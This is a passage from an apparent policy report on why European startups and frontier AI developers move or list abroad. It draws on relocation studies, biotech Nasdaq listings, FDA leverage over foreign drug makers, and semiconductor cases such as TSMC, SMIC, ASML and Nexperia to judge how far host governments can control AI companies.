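The other studies do less to separate cause from selection. Domnick and colleagues compare startups with and without venture capital, but venture funds look for companies that could grow very quickly, and those companies also have the most reason to go abroad. The European Investment Bank contacted 440 companies and interviewed 91 that had moved or were considering it. Founders who stayed might have the same complaints about Europe, but the study has no group of them for comparison.

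Weik, Braun and Achleitner studied sales abroad and founders' emigration using a different instrument, the money flowing into American buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds and other large investors often decide how much to put into private equity as a whole, so when buyout funds raise more money, American venture funds also have more to spend, for reasons unrelated to European startups. On this test, foreign investors still made it more likely that a company would be sold or listed abroad and that its founders would emigrate. But the result could be misleading, because a boom could both increase the money flowing into buyout funds and make American companies keener to buy.

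Foreign investors probably cause some moves, but they cannot account for most of them. About 1,030 startups in the study had an American investor in their first round. If American investment explains the whole 10-point effect, these investors caused roughly 100 of the 647 moves. Investors who joined later, or whom founders hoped to attract, would add to that number. Nine in ten American first-round investments financed a European startup without moving it.

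Some evidence also points to a shortage of money at home as part of the reason. American investment raised the chance of moving by 17 percentage points for startups without revenue, but by only 7 points for those with revenue. The effect was also larger in countries with less venture capital relative to the size of the economy. UCLA Anderson Review reports a related pattern outside the United States, where startups with foreign investors became more likely to move as they added domestic ones. The researchers suggest that these companies may have used up the local capital.

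### Talent, customers, computing and networks

The founders the European Investment Bank interviewed were mostly happy with Europe's engineers, whom they considered skilled and cheaper than American ones. They had more trouble finding people who could sell complex products. This fits how they split their companies, and it makes technical talent an unlikely reason for most moves.

Talent may matter more before a company exists. Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues (2022) found that immigrants made up about 20 percent of founders of American venture-backed companies over 30 years, and that most often they had first come to the country for higher education. A German who takes a doctorate at Stanford and starts a company nearby hasn't relocated a company, so the relocation counts leave this case out. In an industry that depends on a small number of researchers, losing people this way could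 hurt their home countries more than losing companies that leave.

Access to customers is a more serious alternative explanation for why companies move. Founders in the bank's interviews said they moved mainly for funding and access to a large market. Conti and Guzman (2023), in *What Is the US Comparative Advantage in Entrepreneurship?*, studied Israeli startups that moved to the United States and tried to adjust for the fact that stronger companies are more likely to go. The movers raised more money, were more likely to hold an American trademark, and were more likely to be bought, at higher prices, but they did not produce more patents. Conti and Guzman conclude that the investors, consumers and corporate buyers in the United States all matter.

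In Weik's study, European companies that moved had no higher sales than those that stayed, and foreign investors had no stronger effect on moving in countries with small economies. The comparison by economy size is a weak test because even Germany is a small market compared with the United States, as Weik's team acknowledges. Israel's home market is smaller still, which may be why customers matter more in the Israeli results.

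Law may also explain why companies move. *Corporate relocation in venture capital finance* (2009) found that economic conditions and better laws both motivated moves to the United States. Weik's team argues against a legal or tax motive, because startups moved towards their investors and did not cluster in business-friendly states such as Delaware. But the team counted only moves of the main executive office, so it would have missed a startup that put its parent company in Delaware and kept its office in Berlin. Investors' preference for American company law is a good explanation for where startups put their legal seat, even if it does not explain where people work.

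None of these studies tests whether the need for computing power moves companies. The youngest startups in Weik's data first raised money in 2014, when few of them would have needed thousands of specialised chips. A developer can rent computing from another country, so it need not move its headquarters for lack of data centres at home. But it still needs capital to pay the rent. DeepMind's founders solved that problem by selling the company, and they stayed in London.

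Networks are the hardest explanation to separate from money, because investors provide both. Guzman's *Go West Young Firm* studied American startups that moved to Silicon Valley. After moving, they raised more money and had more patents, products and revenue, partly because they learned from the companies around them. They could already sell to American customers under American law, so the gain came from being in Silicon Valley itself. This supports Mallaby's view that Silicon Valley's network matters, and it suggests that a public fund could reduce the pressure to leave but would not match everything founders find in California. Guzman also suggests that most startups stay put because moving is hard on the founders personally, which gives any home country some protection against losing them.

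### What carries over to frontier AI

Evidence on when companies move is probably useful for understanding frontier developers too. In Weik's data, the median mover was three years old, and nearly half of all moves took place within a year before or after the first venture round. Moving later is harder, partly because Germany, France and the Netherlands may tax the rise in value of a company's patents and other intellectual property when it transfers them abroad. A public growth fund that invests only once a developer is worth billions may therefore invest after the company has settled in a country. The fund could still influence that earlier choice if founders and their first investors trust that the money will be there when they need it.

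The European cases also fit the finding that most foreign investment leaves the headquarters in place. DeepMind took money from Thiel and stayed in London, and Mistral has several American investors and remains in Paris. But two cases are too few to show how large the risk is. If each developer had a 6 percent chance of moving, there would be an 88 percent chance that both stayed. Even if each had a 30 percent chance, as the unicorn figure might suggest, both would stay about half the time.

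The average company that moved in Shi and his co-authors' data raised $60 million. Mistral's €3 billion round in September 2026 was more than 50 times as large, and few countries can supply that much. American investors had a stronger effect where venture capital was scarcer, so they might have a stronger pull on a frontier developer than on an ordinary startup. But the researchers measured that effect using differences in venture capital such as the one between Ireland and Britain, and nobody knows whether it grows in proportion when the shortage is in the tens of billions.

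Venture funds like to have their companies nearby, and their partners sit on boards and introduce founders to the next investor. Large strategic investors such as Amazon, Nvidia and Samsung can get what they want from a developer through contracts for computing or chips, wherever its office is. They may therefore be less likely than venture funds to ask a developer to move, though they may still gain influence over what it buys.

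It is also unclear what kind of company a frontier developer resembles. Science|Business reports that IT services and life sciences companies moved more often than manufacturers and other companies with expensive equipment. A developer needs more equipment than almost any startup in these studies but often rents it, so its headquarters may be as easy to move as a software company's. Governments paid little attention to most of the startups in these studies but may care a great deal about an AI company such as Manus, whose Chinese founders moved it to Singapore.

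## Comparing biotechnology: firms that list abroad and stay at home

The relocation studies cover many kinds of startup, most of which needed far less money than an AI developer. Biotechnology companies, which use living cells and their molecules to develop medicines, are a closer match. European biotechs have sold shares in New York for decades, so their history gives some idea of what would happen to a developer like Mistral if it listed there.

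### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

A biotech company spends years on research and clinical trials before it has anything to sell. The American think tank Brookings (2016) explains that such a company depends on venture capital, selling shares to the public, and large pharmaceutical companies, which fund its research or buy its shares, usually in return for marketing rights. Google and Amazon have a similar relationship with Anthropic.

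Many biotechs keep losing money after they list. The accounting firm EY's annual survey, *How can biopharma keep its balance?* (2026), puts the combined losses of listed American and European biotechs at $35 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. A third of the smaller companies ended 2025 with less than a year's cash.

The sums are much smaller than in AI, though. The biotechs in EY's survey raised a combined $68.5 billion in 2025, including debt, slightly more than Anthropic raised in its May round. Kailera Therapeutics set a record for the sector in April 2026 with a $718 million IPO, less than one percent of what Anthropic raised in its own IPO.

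A biotech can also patent its drug, which keeps rivals from copying it for years and gives the company something to license or sell. An AI developer's lead may last only months. And a biotech must win government approval before selling a drug, so it has to run trials in stages. Investors can pay for one trial and use the result to decide whether to pay for the next.

If European investors struggle to fund biotech companies that need $100 million, an AI developer that needs billions should find it even harder to raise money from them. But judging an unproven drug takes specialist scientific knowledge, whereas ordinary fund managers know how to assess a developer with large sales. The comparison with biotech may therefore exaggerate how hard it is for AI developers to find investors who understand their business.

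### Investors stay closer than scientists

*The Spatial Clustering of Science and Capital* (Powell, Koput and colleagues, 2002) studied the locations of American biotechs and their venture investors, and found that more than half of the biotechs received money from local venture funds between 1988 and 1999. The paper's explanation is that much of what investors need to know about a young drug company is hard to write down, so they learn it by meeting the scientists, and they carry lessons from one project to another.

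Biotech companies with distant investors were older and larger, and their research was closer to producing a medicine. Venture funds also invested further from home as they grew. So a biotech company usually needs a nearby investor at the start but can later raise money from far away without moving.

Biotech clusters can be very small. In *Spatial collocation and venture capital in the US biotechnology industry*, Kolympiris, Kalaitzandonakes and Miller found that a biotech's venture funding was linked to that of other biotechs within ten miles, but not beyond. Nearby companies may share investors or draw on the same strong university, and the ten-mile limit does not show which of these matters.

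Scientists work together over much longer distances. *Does Geography Matter for Science-Based Firms?* covers 5,143 biotech research papers whose co-authors were about 1,500 miles apart on average. A few overseas partners can raise this average considerably, but it is still far more than ten miles. A country can therefore have excellent scientists who publish with colleagues in Boston but few investors willing to back them.

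Showing that the money causes the clustering is harder. Ewens and Chen (2025), in *Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration*, tested this using an American rule that restricted banks' investments in venture funds and mainly hurt regions that already had little venture capital. Venture firms one standard deviation more exposed to the rule (roughly a typical difference between firms) had funds about 20 percent smaller. Startups in the affected states raised less money at lower valuations, and some moved to other states.

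This is stronger causal evidence than most of the relocation studies provide, because the shortage came from a change in banking rules rather than the startups' own plans. However, it covers startups in general, and moving between American states is much easier than moving from Germany to America.

### Why European biotechs list on Nasdaq

Nine European biotechs raised $1.2 billion through IPOs in New York in 2020, while others raised a total of $158 million on continental European exchanges, according to Bloomberg's *New York’s Promise of High Rewards Reels In Europe Biotech IPOs*. The average New York IPO raised about $133 million, nearly as much as all the continental ones together.

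That was a boom year, but other counts show the same pattern. S&P Global (2021) found that 22 European biotech and pharmaceutical companies had listed in New York since 2018, compared with 13 in Europe. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2026), a staff paper on a proposed law, counts 67 EU biotechs that listed on Nasdaq between 2015 and 2021. About 60 percent of them had no listing in the EU, so roughly 27 were listed in both places.

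Most European healthcare companies still list at home, and those that go abroad are mainly early-stage biotechs. ION Analytics' *Listing in America* counts 82 healthcare and pharmaceutical companies from Europe, the Middle East and Africa that had listed on EU markets since 2017, and 33 that had listed in the United States. Sofinnova Partners' *Can Europe finance and keep its biotech winners?* (2026) seems to exaggerate the move abroad. It says that 66 of the 67 EU biotechs that went public over six years listed outside the EU, which is hard to square with the Commission's figures. Sofinnova is a venture capital firm that wants European institutions to put more money into funds like its own.

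Europe has enough money for these companies but is short of people who can judge their trials. An investor told S&P Global that a cancer company needs more than $100 million to run two or more mid-stage trials, a sum that European savings could easily cover. The finance chief of Vaccitech, an Oxford company that listed on Nasdaq in 2021, said American investors understood its technology better. An investor told ION Analytics that Europe has few specialist fund managers and that analysts therefore give European biotechs poor coverage. Fewer biotechs then list in Europe, which gives funds less reason to hire specialists.

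The funding gap between Europe and the United States begins before the IPO. Veugelers and Amaral-Garcia (2024), in *Financing EU Health Innovation*, found that Europe had about a quarter as many late-stage health venture deals as the United States, and that the average deal was somewhat less than half the size. These figures imply that European companies received about an eighth as much late-stage health venture funding, so many have probably looked for American investors before considering a stock exchange.

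### The market closed and reopened

Nasdaq became a much less reliable source of money after 2021. EY counts 158 American and European biotech IPOs in 2021 and only 16 in 2025, which raised a total of $2.2 billion. American offerings accounted for 96 percent of that total. The largest European offering raised $88.4 million, so it must have accounted for nearly all the rest. European exchanges did not make up the shortfall when American investors lost interest.

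Investors became more willing to buy biotech IPOs in early 2026. Biopharma companies raised $1.7 billion in IPOs in the first quarter, the most in any quarter since 2021 (BioPharma Dive, 2026). The Belgian company Agomab raised $200 million on Nasdaq in February (BioWorld), more than twice as much as the largest European biotech IPO of the previous year.

European companies in other industries are also listing abroad. ION Analytics' *European issuers cross the Atlantic in search of deeper capital pools* (2026) reports that four European companies had raised $6 billion in American IPOs by late August, compared with $2.1 billion raised by nine companies in all of 2025. The two largest were a German maker of power equipment and an Italian app developer. A government that relies on foreign exchanges to fund its companies should expect the supply of money to vary with the mood of foreign investors.

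### What happened to the German companies

Affimed, a cancer drug company in Heidelberg, raised about $56 million on Nasdaq in 2014. Its chief executive, Adi Hoess, told DW in *German biotech goes Nasdaq* (2015) that the IPO had secured the company's jobs for at least two years, whereas before it had enough money for six months at most. The Frankfurt stock exchange had not had a biotech IPO for nearly a decade. Affimed stayed in Germany until it filed for insolvency in May 2025.

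BioNTech, which developed a Covid-19 vaccine with the American company Pfizer, listed on Nasdaq in 2019 and kept its headquarters in Mainz. CureVac, in Tübingen, also worked on a Covid-19 vaccine. The German government bought about 23 percent of the company for €300 million in June 2020, after reports that the American government wanted to secure its vaccine for the United States. CureVac listed on Nasdaq two months later, with its legal seat in the Netherlands and its laboratories still in Germany. Its first vaccine performed poorly in trials, and BioNTech agreed to buy the company in 2025.

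Some companies did move part of their business. Pieris, a Bavarian company that went public in the United States in 2014, moved its headquarters to Boston but kept laboratories in Bavaria. MorphoSys, a company near Munich already listed in Frankfurt, added a Nasdaq listing in 2018. The Swiss company Novartis bought it in 2024 and then decided to close its sites near Munich and in Boston, cutting about 330 jobs.

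In these five cases, a Nasdaq listing did not by itself take the laboratories away, but five well-known companies are not enough to estimate how often listing abroad leads to a move. Affimed ran out of money, and MorphoSys lost its sites after a larger company bought it. American companies make about 40 percent of the acquisitions of EU biotech startups, according to the European Commission. For a government that cares about where research happens, who may buy a company probably matters more than where its shares trade, as DeepMind's history also suggests.

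### Hong Kong's Chapter 18A

In 2018 Hong Kong tried to attract biotechs to its exchange by adding Chapter 18A to its listing rules, which admits biotechs that have no revenue. A company needs an expected market value of at least HK$1.5 billion and at least one drug or other product that has passed its early tests. It must also have funding from an experienced investor and enough cash to cover 125 percent of its costs for the next year. Its shares carry a "B" in their trading name to warn buyers that it hasn't met the ordinary financial requirements.

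About 80 companies appear to have used this route by the end of 2025. The exchange's 2018 reform had brought in 122 listings by then. KPMG's *HKEX’s consultation on proposals to enhance listing competitiveness* (2026) reports that 31 companies had listed with weighted voting rights and 19 had made secondary listings, ten of them with such rights. If the 31 include those ten, the two groups total 40 companies, which leaves 82 biotechs.

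Most of these companies have their laboratories in mainland China. Shanghai's Genfleet Therapeutics raised $234 million in its September 2025 IPO, and its shares closed the first day at about twice the offer price, according to BioWorld. The listings brought Hong Kong work for its banks and lawyers, but little of the research. Zhipu and MiniMax likewise kept their staff on the mainland when they listed under Chapter 18C.

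BeiGene, a cancer drug company founded in Beijing, shows how far a company can separate its stock listings, legal seat and research. It listed on Nasdaq in 2016, in Hong Kong in 2018 and in Shanghai in 2021. In 2025 it moved its legal seat from the Cayman Islands to Switzerland and changed its name to BeOne Medicines. None of the three exchanges gained control over where it did its research.

Survival is harder to judge, because a biotech can keep its listing long after investors have lost most of their money. Asclepis, the first company to use Chapter 18A, fell below its IPO price within weeks. Innovent, from Suzhou, grew its sales enough to drop the "B" from its name. The exchange's March 2026 proposals would open Chapter 18A, like Chapter 18C, to companies that already meet the ordinary tests. Biotech shares fell heavily in Hong Kong after 2021. They also fell in America, where weak companies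 were more likely to disappear. According to EY, the number of listed American and European biotechs dropped from 977 in 2021 to 758 in 2025.

### How the American drug regulator reaches foreign companies

The United States has strong regulatory leverage over drug makers based abroad. A company cannot sell a new drug there until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it as safe and effective. The FDA reviews the trial data and may inspect the factory, even if it is abroad, and border officials can turn away unapproved drugs. The law applies to the product, regardless of where the company has its legal seat or lists its shares.

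Innovent and BeiGene listed in Hong Kong but still needed FDA approval to sell their drugs in the United States. In 2022, the FDA declined to approve a lung cancer drug that Innovent and its American partner Eli Lilly had tested only in China, after the agency's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 to ask for another trial. The same year, the FDA postponed a decision on a BeiGene cancer drug because travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of China.

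The American government has since used access to its market to demand much more than safety. In July 2025 it wrote to 17 drug companies asking for lower prices, and it was also threatening tariffs on imported medicines. All 17 have made deals, according to EY, and companies with pricing deals are exempt from the 100 percent tariff on patented drugs that the government announced in April 2026. Four European companies, AstraZeneca, Roche, GSK and Novartis, announced American investments worth $153 billion in total, though they may have planned some of this spending anyway. Having their headquarters in Britain and Switzerland did not protect these companies from American pressure.

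The FDA can keep a drug out of America, but it cannot stop a company from developing the drug or selling it elsewhere. Innovent went on selling its drug in China. A regulator's leverage also depends on the size of its market. EY reports that some companies now delay or skip European launches, because the American government wants American prices to match those in other rich countries and a low European price could reduce what the companies earn in America. A small country that makes heavy demands could end up without the product.

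### Whether this would work for AI

Drug regulation works well across borders partly because of what a drug is. AI models differ in several ways that matter to a regulator.

| Source of leverage | Medicines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | The law requires it | Most countries do not |
| Control at the border | Officials can stop a shipment | People can use a model online or download it |
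| Oversight before sale | Companies need permission to test drugs on people | Developers can usually train and use models internally without permission |
| An agreed test | Trials measure a defined effect on patients | Researchers disagree about what tests show, and developers change models often |
| Need for the market's money | Strong in rich countries | Strong for developers that sell access, weak for those that give models away |

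A government can change the first of these by passing a law, and the EU's AI Act already imposes duties on companies that offer models in Europe. A government can also make up for some of its weakness at the border, because a developer that sells to businesses needs contracts, payments and often local staff, and most large companies will not use a product that their government has banned. A few people might still reach a banned model through a foreign connection, but the developer would lose most of its revenue in that country. A company that has to earn back tens of billions of dollars has good reason to avoid that loss.

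This reasoning does not work for a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and no government can recall the copies. The developer may also earn little in the country that objects, so a sales ban there would cost it almost nothing.

Harm from AI can also cross borders, which harm from medicines rarely does. An unsafe drug mostly hurts the people who take it, so a country can protect its patients by keeping the drug out. But criminals abroad could use an AI model to attack a country's hospitals even if nobody there can buy it. A sales ban would not prevent such attacks, or any harm a model caused inside the developer's own systems before release.

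The government of a large market could therefore probably get test results, disclosures and product changes from a foreign developer that wants to sell there, much as the FDA gets trial data and factory visits. To control how a developer trains a model, or what it does with the model before release, a government would more likely need authority over the company, its staff or its computers.

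## Comparing semiconductors: patient capital and control through suppliers

Chipmaking resembles frontier AI more closely than biotechnology does. A leading chip company can spend $20 billion or more a year on factories and machines, and governments care about its products for military as well as commercial reasons. Several of the strongest chip companies developed in places where private investors would not have funded them, so they relied on patient capital, which is money from an owner who can wait many years for a return. Their host governments then found that foreign suppliers, and those suppliers' governments, had a lot of control over what the companies could make and sell.

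### The Taiwanese state and TSMC

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the ones Nvidia designs for AI. It began operating in February 1987. In Computer History Museum's *An Evening with Morris Chang in conversation with Jen-Hsun Huang* (2007), its founder, Morris Chang, said that the government supplied 48 percent of TSMC's initial $220 million, the Dutch electronics company Philips 27 percent, and about a dozen Taiwanese investors the rest. TechInsights, which analyses chips, gives a total of $282 million, most of it paid in 1988, but nearly the same percentages for the first payment.

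Investors had good reasons to hesitate. TSMC planned to be a foundry, a factory that makes chips other companies designed, and in 1987 almost every company that designed chips also made them. In SEMI's *Oral History Interview*, Chang explains that such companies would send TSMC work only when their own factories were full, or when a product was losing money. TSMC was also two and a half generations behind the leaders in technology. Intel and Texas Instruments declined to invest, according to SemiWiki.

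Chang thinks he persuaded two or three of the Taiwanese investors, and he says the others were "coerced by the government". The largest of these had orders to take a 5 percent stake and wanted to cut it to 2 or 3 percent, until Taiwan's premier called to ask whether the investor supported government policy.

TSMC needed less patience from its investors than this history might suggest. Chang calls the first four years touch and go, but the company lost money only in 1987 and 1990. The state's main contribution was to invest first, when nobody could show that the business had customers. From 1991, more and more companies designed chips without owning factories, and TSMC put its profits into new capacity and grew by an average of more than 50 percent a year through the decade. It listed in Taiwan in 1994, at a value of $4 billion, and in New York in 1997. By then it was an established business,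 and its factories stayed in Taiwan.

The $220 million was about 0.2 to 0.3 percent of Taiwan's annual output at the time. The same share of France's output today would be $7 billion to $10 billion, about as much investor money as Anthropic used to reach the frontier. A determined government could raise that much, but TSMC never needed reserves like Anthropic's to reassure its suppliers.

### Samsung's chips and the rest of the group

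Samsung funded its chip business from a family-controlled group whose other businesses included insurance, food and consumer electronics. Its founder, Lee Byung-chul, announced in February 1983 that it would make memory chips. Many people thought that only a country with more than 100 million people and an income above $10,000 a head could support such an industry, according to The Asia Business Daily's *What Are the "Tokyo Declaration" and the "New Management Declaration"?*. South Korea had about 40 million people and an income of around $2,000 a head.

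Samsung chose DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, because it suited mass production. It had working samples by December 1983, using a design licensed from the American company Micron. Then the market collapsed, and by 1985 a chip that had sold for $3.50 cost $0.35. *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history with no named author, puts Samsung's accumulated chip losses at more than $300 million by the end of 1986, which was more than the chip business's entire equity. The parent group covered the losses. The exact figure is uncertain given the anonymous source, but an independent company in that position would have had to find new investors or close.

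Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. In Martin's *How Samsung Got Into the Chip Business*, an engineer who joined in 1985 explains that the company kept investing when prices fell, so that newer and cheaper production was ready before each downturn. By 2022, Samsung and its Korean rival SK hynix together had about 71 percent of the DRAM market, according to The Asia Business Daily's *History of D-RAM, the Hero of Korea's Semiconductor Miracle*.

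Google pays for DeepMind in much the same way, except that Samsung's owner and its factories were in the same country.

These successes reveal little about how likely the approach is to work. Britain tried something similar in 1978, when a state body committed £50 million to found the chipmaker Inmos. The government sold its stake to the British company Thorn EMI in 1984, and a Franco-Italian company later bought the business. Inmos had good engineers and an inventive processor, but its owners did not keep funding it through the bad years as Samsung did with its chip business. Although TSMC and Samsung show that a country can build a chip industry without a deep private capital market, public money at the start may not be enough.

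### China's chip funds and SMIC

China has put more public money into chips than Taiwan or Korea did at the start. In 2014 its government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first phase, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The three phases total roughly $100 billion over ten years, less than the one funding round OpenAI announced in March 2026.

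Some of the fund's investments went badly. Tsinghua Unigroup, whose businesses the fund had backed, went through a court-led restructuring in 2021, and in 2022 the Chinese authorities opened corruption investigations into several of the fund's managers.

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, is headquartered in Shanghai and incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It listed in Hong Kong and New York in 2004. In May 2019 it announced that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing low trading volumes and the cost of American reporting. In July 2020 it listed on Shanghai's STAR Market and raised about 53 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), including extra shares its banks could sell, in one of the largest share sales on the mainland in a decade.

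SMIC could therefore replace New York as a source of money, but it could not replace its suppliers. Chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns on silicon, and only ASML makes them. SMIC ordered one in 2018 but never received it. In December 2020 the American government put SMIC on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending controlled American goods and technology to listed organisations without a licence.

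By 2023 SMIC was making fairly advanced chips for Huawei with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines by exposing each layer of the chip several times. This takes longer and spoils more chips. More money helped SMIC work around its lack of the newer machine, but SMIC still could not buy one.

### Arm and SK hynix list away from home

Arm designs the processors in nearly every smartphone and licenses the designs to other companies. It is incorporated in England, has its headquarters in Cambridge, and employs more people in Britain than anywhere else. Its controlling owner is SoftBank, a Japanese investment company that bought it in 2016 for about £24 billion. When SoftBank decided to return Arm to the stock market, British ministers lobbied for a London listing. SoftBank and Arm chose to list only on Nasdaq. The IPO, in September 2023, raised $4.9 billion and valued Arm at about $54 billion.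 SoftBank kept about 90 percent of the shares and received all the proceeds.

London lost the share trading and the fees, and Britain's securities regulator lost oversight of the listing, but Arm's legal seat and engineers stayed where they were. SoftBank's purchase of Arm in 2016 had mattered more for jobs. To win support for the purchase, SoftBank made legally binding promises to keep the headquarters in Cambridge and double Arm's British staff within five years. It met the staffing target, but in March 2022, about six months after the five years ended, Arm said it would cut up to 15 percent of its workforce, mostly in Britain and the United States.

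Britain also kept the power to block a sale of Arm. Nvidia agreed to buy the company for $40 billion in 2020 but gave up in February 2022, after competition authorities in America, Britain and the EU raised objections. Arm was private at the time, so the British review did not depend on where its shares traded.

SK hynix, the leading maker of the fast memory that AI chips need, followed a similar pattern with a much larger sum, raising $26.5 billion on Nasdaq in July 2026. Fortune (2026) calls this the largest American listing ever by a foreign company. Investors bought American depositary receipts, each representing a tenth of a share listed in Seoul. According to Yonhap's *SK hynix prices its mega US listing at $149 per share* (2026), analysts expected the listing to narrow the valuation gap between SK hynix and its American rival Micron.

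SK hynix remains Korean by almost every measure. Its American prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), lists Seoul as still the main market for its shares. The new shares come to about 2.4 percent of the company, and the money will pay for a factory and a packaging plant in South Korea and for EUV machines. A profitable, well-known company can thus raise more in New York than most European exchanges could supply, while giving up very little ownership and building at home. An AI developer that still loses money would be in a weaker position to do this.

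The United States had power over SK hynix before the listing. In September 2020 the company stopped selling to Huawei because an American rule covered chips made anywhere with certain American technology. Since October 2022 it has also needed American permission to send some equipment to its own factories in China. It first received permission for one year, then a general authorisation in 2023. In August 2025 the American government announced that it would withdraw the authorisation at the end of the year, and it then granted a licence for 2026 only. The listing added disclosure duties under American securities law, but deciding each year what equipment the Chinese factories may receive gives the American government much more power over the company.

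### How American rules reach ASML

ASML, based in the Dutch town of Veldhoven, is the strongest European example of hosting. Philips co-founded it in 1984, and its customers later helped pay for EUV, which took well over a decade to develop. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy 23 percent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to put €1.4 billion into its research. The shares normally carried no votes, an arrangement much like Anthropic's with its strategic investors.

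ASML is a Dutch company and needs a Dutch licence to export its most advanced machines. The American government can influence those exports in several ways:

- Goods made in the United States, including spare parts, can need an American licence wherever they go.
- A foreign machine can need one if it contains more than a set share of controlled American parts by value. For China, the threshold is normally 25 percent. If a machine costs $120 million, $24 million of controlled American parts would leave it outside the rule and $36 million would bring it inside.
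- The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts at all, if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. This is the type of rule that ended SK hynix's sales to Huawei.
- American citizens and residents need permission to help certain Chinese chip factories, even if they work for a foreign company.

In SMIC's case, American officials found that the EUV machine's American content was below 25 percent. They could not block the sale themselves, so they pressed the Dutch government to block it. The table lists the main decisions that followed.

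| Date | Decision | Government |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | ASML's licence to ship SMIC's EUV machine runs out, and the government does not renew it | Dutch, under American pressure |
| October 2022 | New limits on equipment for advanced Chinese chip factories, and on Americans who work with them; ASML tells its American staff to stop serving customers in China | American |
| September 2023 | Newer DUV machines need an export licence | Dutch, after talks with America and Japan |
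| October 2023 | The 25 percent threshold falls to zero for some older DUV machines bound for advanced Chinese factories | American |
| September 2024 | The same older machines need a Dutch licence | Dutch |
| April 2026 | Members of Congress introduce the MATCH Act, which would cover more machines and their servicing | American (proposed) |

The October 2023 rule did not apply where the exporting country had its own control on the machine. The Netherlands therefore regained control over licensing by adopting a restriction that the United States wanted. Dutch officials issue the licences and can still disagree about a particular customer, but Washington largely set the limits on their decisions.

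The MATCH Act would make this explicit by giving allies 150 days to match American restrictions, after which the Commerce Department would itself have to apply American controls to their equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. ASML's finance chief argues that the limits would push Chinese companies to build their own machines sooner. The Dutch foreign ministry calls such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch parliament backed ASML as a vote in Congress approached.

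Hosting ASML gave the Netherlands some leverage. In 2019 the American government had to ask the Dutch government, because no other country could grant or refuse that licence. But ASML also depends on the United States, where it makes the light sources for its EUV machines and has important customers, so an open fight with Washington would hurt the company and therefore the Dutch government. A host's leverage over a company is weaker when the company needs something that another government can withhold.

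### The Dutch government takes on Nexperia's owner

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in enormous numbers. It is based in Nijmegen and was once part of Philips. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, took control in 2019. Because Nexperia had a Dutch legal seat and a Chinese owner, it became a direct test of whether legal seat or ownership matters more.

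American rules also played a part. The United States added Wingtech to its Entity List in December 2024. According to court documents, American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to avoid being listed too. On September 29, the United States extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed firms.

The next day, the Dutch economy minister used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used in this way before. His order, which he made public on October 12, let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year. He aimed to prevent the company from moving operations to China, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders extra measures in Nexperia-Wingtech fight* (2026). Separately, the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Wingtech's founder,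 Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and gave control of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia to a Dutch lawyer.

China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which cut and packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips. European and Japanese carmakers warned that they might have to stop production, and Honda cut output at some plants. China began to allow some exports in November, after Presidents Trump and Xi met. The Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19, but the court's measures stayed in place.

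A year later the dispute was still unresolved. In September 2026 a Chinese court froze 2.14 billion yuan ($318 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, a Dutch equipment maker, according to China Daily's *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court* (2026). In November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's Chinese business to stop interfering with the company, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech will appeal and considers the ruling to have no legal effect in China. Wingtech's shares had fallen more than 70 percent since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

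The court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest.

The Dutch state could remove a foreign owner's chief executive within days, a power that Britain has never used over DeepMind, but the Dutch could not make Nexperia's factory in China ship chips. The Dutch and Chinese governments each controlled the part of Nexperia on their own territory, and customers depended on both parts.

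### Whether AI companies would behave like chip companies

AI developers need capital, as chipmakers did, but AI leaves less room for a late starter. TSMC could sell chips that were two and a half generations behind because many products did not need the newest ones. Samsung sold a standard product and could gain on its rivals by making it more cheaply. An AI developer that is well behind competes with models that are free to download. It may still win customers who want a domestic supplier, as Mistral does, but the free models limit what it can charge, a constraint TSMC did not face with its early products.

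The comparison with semiconductors applies more directly to strategic value. A government that would override the owner of a company making simple car chips would probably do the same to the owner of an AI company whose models its army or hospitals used. Investors know this, and Wingtech's fall in value gives foreign owners reason to think carefully before buying a developer in a country with such powers. A host that wants foreign money therefore has to consider how often it uses those powers.

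AI developers also depend on a few suppliers. Nearly all of them train on chips with American designs, most of which TSMC makes using ASML's machines. A country that hosts a developer but none of these suppliers could end up like China with SMIC, able to pay for equipment that another government won't let it buy. A developer can avoid importing chips by renting computing abroad, but the country hosting the data centre can then cut it off. ASML has bargaining power because no other company makes EUV machines, but frontier developers have close competitors, so hosting one gives a government much less to offer or withhold.

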